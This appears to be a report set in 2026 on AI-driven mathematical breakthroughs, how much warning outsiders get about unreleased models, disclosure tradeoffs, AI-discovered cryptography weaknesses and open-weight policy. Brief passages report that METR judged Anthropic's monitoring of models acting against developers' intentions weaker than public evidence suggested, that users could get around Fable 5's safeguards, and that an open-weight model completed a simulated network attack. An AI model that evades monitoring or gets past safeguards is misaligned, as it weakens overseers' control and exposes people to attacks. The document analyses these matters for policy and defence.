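Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these problems had full solutions and another 27% had solutions to special cases. For 42% of the 372, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% of them. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs.

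The October results also took little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes solution had used at least 6,500 times as many. The comparison is unfair to that solution, since the problem was harder than most, but it fits Brown's idea that a demonstration using a lot of compute can show what will soon be routine, in this case 28 days later.

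One of the October proofs concerned the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie in a strip where a coordinate called the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis puts them on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, nobody had proved that a band of any fixed width along the edges of the strip was free of zeros. OpenAI's model proved that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

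On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with an unreleased Claude model. Independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, 73 days after OpenAI's.

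Three days later the two companies arrived at the same place within hours. Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number one can calculate from a square table of numbers. (A similar quantity, the determinant, is easy.) Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof first and OpenAI released one later the same day. For a table with n rows, they showed that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

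Anthropic: e^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: e^(c × (log n)^(5/4))

where c is a positive constant, not necessarily the same in both. Any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰, can be written as e^(100 × log n). Since 4/3 and 5/4 are both greater than 1, both expressions eventually exceed every such power, which is what Valiant's conjecture requires. The different exponents suggest that OpenAI had a proof of its own and did not adapt Anthropic's that afternoon.

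Anyone can use a published theorem, but that doesn't enable them to prove the next one, so a rival's own comparable result is better evidence that it has caught up. By that standard, Anthropic needed at most 73 days to match OpenAI, and by late November neither was clearly ahead.

### What mathematicians expected

A few mathematicians got early notice directly from OpenAI. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes an August summit there, where participants took it as a premise for discussion that AI would become "robustly superhuman" at mathematics. The premise did not include a date. Litt published this account on 11 August, four weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so anyone could have read it.

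Others learned of a coming jump by rumour. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, began getting text messages on the morning of 11 September about a rumour that OpenAI had a proof of it. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Minzer at first thought the rumour was a joke, but friends advised him to publish anything he had. In the 25 days before the proof came out, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own, a rare case of outsiders using a few weeks' warning.

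Experts were fairly good at predicting the answers to these problems, but they misjudged how soon the answers would come and who would find them. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years and never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that nobody had seriously doubted another of the October theorems, that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory, and that researchers were already close to proving a third. But a problem Aaronson helped pose in 2007 turned out the opposite way from what most specialists expected.

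The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of a jump that surprised experts and forecasters. About a month before the proof, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, publicly estimated that humans and AI would solve it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035, according to a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These forecasts came after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) calls the news "a huge surprise" despite everything that had happened earlier that year.

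The October result on zeros could have served as a warning. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined anyone would prove without also proving the full hypothesis. It could have meant that a proof of the full hypothesis was close, or that AI had found an approach that led no further, and the mathematics alone couldn't show which.

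Younger mathematicians had become worried before October. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI's big release. DeepTech adds that over three quarters were losing motivation because AI was advancing so fast, and that about 17% were paying $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reproduces the survey question, which asked about career plans. The survey therefore can't show what respondents thought AI would solve or when, and people already worried may have been more likely to answer. Still, it is some evidence that early-career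 mathematicians, who had the most to lose, had noticed the summer's results.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, changed his forecast more openly than any other AI observer. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He said a major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel had better access to AI researchers than almost any other outsider, but he revised his forecast only after the mathematics results were public.

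His inference from mathematics to AI research rests on the idea that much of AI research also consists of well-defined problems with a measurable answer. The inference is open to question because testing a new training method at full scale can take months and a large cluster, while running a proof checker takes very little time or computing power.

### What outsiders can learn about unreleased models

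All the major proofs from late July to 20 November came from models the public could not use. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, trend lines based on public models would increasingly understate the capabilities of the strongest models. The employees' accounts don't include the size of the gap, and outsiders have no standard way to measure it.

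Independent evaluators can see more evidence than the public, but they can't always share it. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version of METR's later study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic also omitted some of the study's most important evidence.

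Few laws require developers to tell the public about a model they haven't released. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest. Its fullest requirements apply to companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies have to publish a report on a particular model only when they deploy it.

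Three months between summaries is long compared with the timelines in these cases. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began to use it, so both events could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. The reporting duty also covers only catastrophic risks, so a model that proves theorems might never appear in a summary.

The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or of the company learning that it will. This could give officials an early sign, though they can't tell much about what a model can do from its training compute. It is less clear how far the duty covers models that never leave the company, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

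Voluntary commitments follow a similar pattern. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, promising to be open about how they manage risks except where this would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They agreed to share the withheld details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Under a White House accord from September 2026, six American companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported on 3 December. Auditors may learn of a jump early, but they can warn others only if they are free to disclose it.

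Most of what the public knows about internal models comes from what companies choose to announce. OpenAI's October release was fairly detailed, and included the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computing power used. Even so, Leech and colleagues found the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

### The intervals compared

The table shows warning in days before or after each release. The figures for company staff are minimums, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly when they first saw what a model could do.

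| Case | Insiders knew | First public sign | Release | Another developer's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | At least 295 days before | 295 days before (report on Q*) | 12 September 2024 | 69 days after (DeepSeek's preview), 130 days (R1, with open weights) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 42 days before | 12 days before (leaked draft) | 7 April 2026 to partners; public counterpart 63 days later | About 2 weeks after for the early version (GPT-5.5); no clear date for the April version |
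| Navier–Stokes solution | Not known | About 37 days before (ten other problems solved) | 8 September 2026 | 73 days after (Anthropic's stronger result) |
| OpenAI's 372 problems | At least 25 days before | About 65 days before (the same ten problems); rumours 25 days before | 6 October 2026 | 45 days after (Anthropic's Riemann proof) |

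## Does holding back papers, code or models give others more time to prepare?

Outsiders learned of Q*, Claude Mythos and the Unique Games proof from leaks and rumours, because the companies had not yet published anything about them. Earlier publication would have given more warning, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted to copy or misuse the work. Withholding a paper, code or weights can slow the spread of a capability, but it can also leave people who should be preparing for it unaware that it exists.

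A defender cares about the difference between two dates:

head start = date attackers get the capability − date defenders can start preparing

The developer's decision can move both. Suppose a company's model finds a new way to break into a common type of server. Attackers could use a published method within a month. They would need nine months to find it themselves if they knew only that it existed, and twelve if they knew nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

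| What the company does | Defenders start | Attackers have the method | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | Month 0 | Month 1 | 1 month |
| Announces the result but keeps the method secret | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| Says nothing | Month 12, when the attacks begin | Month 12 | None |

In this example, keeping the result secret delays attacks longest but doesn't help defenders. Announcing the result without the method works best, even though attacks start three months earlier. This assumes defenders can do something useful without the details. If they can't, the company has to give the method to whoever can repair the servers and hope that nobody leaks it.

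### The arguments over openness

In an early analysis of the problem, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the near term, since more people could use new methods at little cost. He worried mainly about a later race to build machines far more capable than people. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for a few months to make its system safer and still finish first. If it has shared its methods and is only weeks ahead, it would lose the lead by pausing that long, so it may decide not to.

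A secretive leader might also waste its lead, or use it to gain power over everyone else. Bostrom accepted that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can see a project's goals and plans and contribute to its safety work. His argument for secrecy also depends on how long a lead secrecy can produce. Leading companies now publish little about their best models, yet open-weight models still match them within months, so there may be little lead to protect.

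Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Many AI researchers had borrowed their answer from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker, wait for a repair and then publish. This tends to favour defenders, because one company can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers can't assume the same. In their framework, the balance depends on:

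- whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway
- whether they can understand and apply it
- how many more people would work on a defence after publication
- whether an effective defence exists
- how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it

The last two points favour publishing a browser flaw but weigh against publishing a method for imitating voices, because nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. The framework can also favour publishing a method that attackers probably already have. It is hard to apply in practice, though, because developers rarely know what attackers have.

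Supporters of open release add that outsiders can examine a model properly only if they have its weights. The researchers who found that random rewards improved Qwen but not Llama or Olmo needed the weights of all three. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies, and let a hospital or a volunteer programmer check confidential code without sending it to anyone.

They also argue that the added risk is often small. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. The paper found that most existing studies of misuse had not made this comparison well enough to support a conclusion.

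Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the result depends on the baseline. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks harmless, but the total change after ten releases may be large. The evidence has also changed since 2024. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

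### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and generated unusually coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, while it looked for signs of misuse.

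Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own model of the same size on 22 August, before OpenAI released its weights. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing on a dataset rebuilt from OpenAI's description. The public therefore had a similar model after 189 days, although OpenAI kept its own weights private for 264. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced another attempt in June but decided not to release his model after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others.

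OpenAI used the time to study how convincing people found the text and to build a detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's output. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. No obvious wave of misuse followed the full release, so the delay probably prevented little harm. It did give OpenAI practice in releasing a model in stages when mistakes had minor consequences. The announcement may have been more valuable than the delay, since people learned from it that convincing machine-written text was coming.

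### DeepMind's embargo on papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the embargo was meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind sharing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules.

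Nobody outside the company can list the delayed papers, so the effect is hard to measure, but past cases give a rough idea. OpenAI announced GPT a year after Google published the transformer, and a six-month embargo might have delayed GPT by up to six months. However, rivals matched o1 in about four months without a paper to work from. So if a method's results are visible in a product, competitors may catch up before a six-month embargo ends. An embargo should work better if nobody outside the company has seen the method working.

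DeepMind's aim was commercial, and there is no sign that it used the six months to warn anyone. Some of the withheld work would itself have been a kind of warning. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said DeepMind had held back studies showing weaker performance by Google's models and weaknesses in OpenAI's.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

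Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to the middle row of the invented example. The company publicly described what the model could do but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

The head start was real but short, since OpenAI released the roughly comparable GPT-5.5 about two weeks later and the public got Fable 5 after 63 days. Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair. Attackers can also use a published repair to locate the flaw, as GLM 5.3 did to develop its attacks on Firefox. Maintainers of small but widely used programs gained little from Glasswing unless Anthropic had invited them or a partner happened to check their code.

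Closed access also lets a company withdraw a model after release. Days after Fable 5 came out, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it and the restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, Sherwood News reported. Officials had evidence that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and said it might affect other companies' models too, but it turned both models off worldwide. It could not have withdrawn them if it had released their weights. The drawback is that defenders lost access at the same time as everyone else.

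Anthropic and OpenAI soon lost some of their control over who gets early access. In July the White House began deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). However, an official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. OpenAI wrote in an August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that defenders had "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more common.

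### The cryptography findings

A harder decision that autumn involved public-key cryptography, which much of the internet relies on. It lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. In elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), a widely used form, a computer picks a secret number and uses it to calculate a point on a curve. It can safely publish the point because working out the number from it should be practically impossible. A large quantum computer could do so, however, so the American standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that rely on different mathematics, involving grids of points called lattices.

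Anthropic dealt with three findings in different ways in 2026:

| Finding | Became public | Danger to systems in use | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a simplified version of the AES cipher | 28 July | None | Results and explanation |
| A quantum attack on some lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA | 30 November | No practical attack | Papers |
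| A weakness in cryptography now in use, reportedly ECC | 2 December | Not immediate, by official accounts | Only that it exists |

The pattern is sensible. Anthropic could explain its July attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because no production system was at risk. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) says the lattice attack would take quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions". Publishing the attack let other experts check the mathematics while there was plenty of time to adjust the standards.

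The US National Security Agency (NSA) revealed the existence of the third finding on 2 December, when it advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA and two other government bodies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

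OpenAI and Anthropic followed with a joint statement on 5 December. In the version published by Anthropic (2026), they said researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They also said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not name the affected systems. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

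This was a good case for announcing a result without the method, since defenders already had replacements and could start installing them without knowing how the attack works. But installing them takes a long time. Otto gives 2030 as the US government's own deadline and 2029 as Google's. If attackers found the weakness within a year, most organisations would still be exposed. Messages that spies have already recorded would stay exposed even after the switch to new cryptography, which can't protect old copies.

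### How much of the secret stayed secret

Outsiders worked out the likely target almost at once. By 3 December the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had concluded from the NSA's notice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also reasoned that the attack needed only ordinary computers, because the notice mentioned no progress in building quantum ones. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his analysis. It also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and warned people to assume that the problem affected both elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, the other widely used public-key system.

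By 5 December there were numbers too. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on speculation that an attack on an N-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^(N/3) steps, where the best known method had needed 2^(N/2). For the common 256-bit key, that would mean

2^(256/2) = 2^128 steps before

2^(256/3) ≈ 2^85 steps now

or about 7 trillion times less work. Cook estimates that breaking one key would still cost somewhere between $10 million and $1 billion, and that a 384-bit key would restore the old level of security. None of this is confirmed. Two days later the New York Times reported that the weakness was in ECC, though only in a "weaker version", according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*.

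The general subject of the finding stayed secret for at most five days after the notice, while the method is apparently still secret. The vagueness caused alarm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. A bank that can replace only some of its systems this year needs to know whether breaking one key costs $1,000 or $100 million, and whether RSA is safe for now. Officials could probably have told banks more without helping attackers much.

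Google had tried a more precise way to announce a result without revealing the method. In March 2026 it reported that a quantum computer could break a form of ECC with 1,175 logical qubits, at most a twentieth of earlier estimates. It withheld the algorithm and published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without showing them why. According to Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the proof was flawed, and other researchers used it to "prove" that the attack worked without a type of operation it requires. Google corrected the proof in April, but the algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days.

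### Independent discovery

Even if a company keeps a method secret, someone else may discover it independently. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in current cryptography within months of each other, but whether this was independent discovery depends on whether OpenAI already knew of Anthropic's finding. Tangermann, citing the New York Times, writes that Anthropic knew of the flaw by October and that OpenAI "replicate[d]" it in November. The companies say they found the weaknesses "separately".

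If OpenAI was searching without any hint, Anthropic's secrecy gained about a month, at least against its closest rival. If OpenAI had heard that there was something to find, the month shows how quickly a capable developer can follow once it knows. A hint can help a lot. Cottier thought GPT-3's results gave DeepMind the main thing it lacked, and OpenAI's rivals knew little more about o1 than that it worked.

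The number of capable searchers also matters. Suppose each group would need 24 months on average to find a method, with the same chance of success every month. If n groups search independently, the average wait until one of them succeeds is

24 / n months

One group takes 24 months, but the first of four groups finishes in 6 and the first of twelve in 2. Secrecy therefore causes less delay as more developers reach the necessary level, even without leaks. The groups are not really independent, because they train similar models on similar data and ask them similar questions. They can therefore finish close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with Valiant's conjecture.

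Older secrets in cryptography lasted much longer. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found the method now called RSA in 1973, and academics discovered it independently about four years later. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until around 1990. In both cases few outsiders worked on such problems, and they didn't know a solution existed. But many outsiders work on problems like the weakness of 2026, and they know a solution exists.

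### Stopping the research

The US government has tried to hold back discoveries as well as publications. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three had paused, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, says Reuters later confirmed that they had.

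An attack that nobody has developed can't be stolen, but Mowshowitz points out that China could steal the model weights and do the research itself. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries 6 to 9 months later. Mowshowitz guesses about 12 months, and his widest range for the time a pause might gain is a few months to a year or two. In the meantime, defenders would not know which systems were about to fail.

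Goldwasser therefore supports caution about disclosing discoveries, but she thinks slowing discovery down would not stop adversaries. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) OpenAI and Anthropic argue similarly in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". This argument is convenient for companies that want to keep doing the research, but the measured lag of open models supports it.

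The restrictions can also get in the way of defence. On 8 December Anthropic began blocking attempts to use Claude to find new attacks on widely used cryptography. It expects this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but concedes that the block may catch legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, objects that the people doing this work are the ones who have to build replacements for current cryptography. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, leaving start-ups and academics without the tools. The share of sessions is a poor measure of the harm, since there are few cryptographers and nearly all of their sessions might be affected. The NSA denies that it wants to slow technology down.

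### How to measure what secrecy buys

We can't tell from the known cases how long secrets last, because outsiders mostly hear of the ones that got out. A method that a company withheld in 2023 and nobody has found since would be missing from every list. Most of the measurable cases also involve results the developer had announced. GPT-2 took 189 days to replicate, AlphaFold 3 about four months, and o1 between 69 and 130 days. These intervals show how quickly rivals can replicate a result when they have a strong hint, and some rivals also had a paper to work from.

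Better evidence would need a record of dates. OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the dates that would show how long their own secret lasted. A company could write up each withheld finding and publish only a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that reveals nothing about its contents. When the secret is no longer dangerous, the company could release the file, and anyone could check that it matches the hash. If several companies did this, researchers could compare how long groups with and without a hint took to find the same thing, though they would also need to know how much computing power each group had used.

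Researchers should also measure what defenders did with the extra time. If a secret lasts a year but defenders repair only 5% of vulnerable systems by then, the delay was mostly wasted. For the cryptography findings, researchers could track the share of internet connections that use the post-quantum standards.

### The Washington debate over open weights

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that a developer loses control of such a model once its weights are released. OpenAI, which has an open-weight model, was less opposed to openness and wanted it within a "national framework" that it had not spelled out. Officials were more concerned about China. The US trade representative's office regarded Chinese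 distillation of American models as theft, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones.

Critics replied that the two companies stood to gain from rules that burdened their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Advocates of open models feared that a crackdown on distillation would also affect models whose developers had copied nothing. There were no detailed American safety standards for the Chinese models to meet.

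Advocates of openness got their way at first. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing new models before release, which exempted American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government for testing, and participation was voluntary. Two weeks later the White House published a list of 15 critical technologies that did not include open-weight AI, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

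The government therefore planned to test closed models, which a company can switch off, and to exempt open-weight models, which it can't. The exemption is defensible for American open-weight models, because they are months behind the frontier and officials should already have tested a closed model with the same abilities. But the best open models are Chinese, and the plan does not cover them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls offer limited help because they work only at certain chokepoints.

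Xinhua adds that open-weight models may still have to go through the tests later if they make a breakthrough. Testing them would give defenders extra time only if officials noticed the breakthrough before the developer put the weights online.
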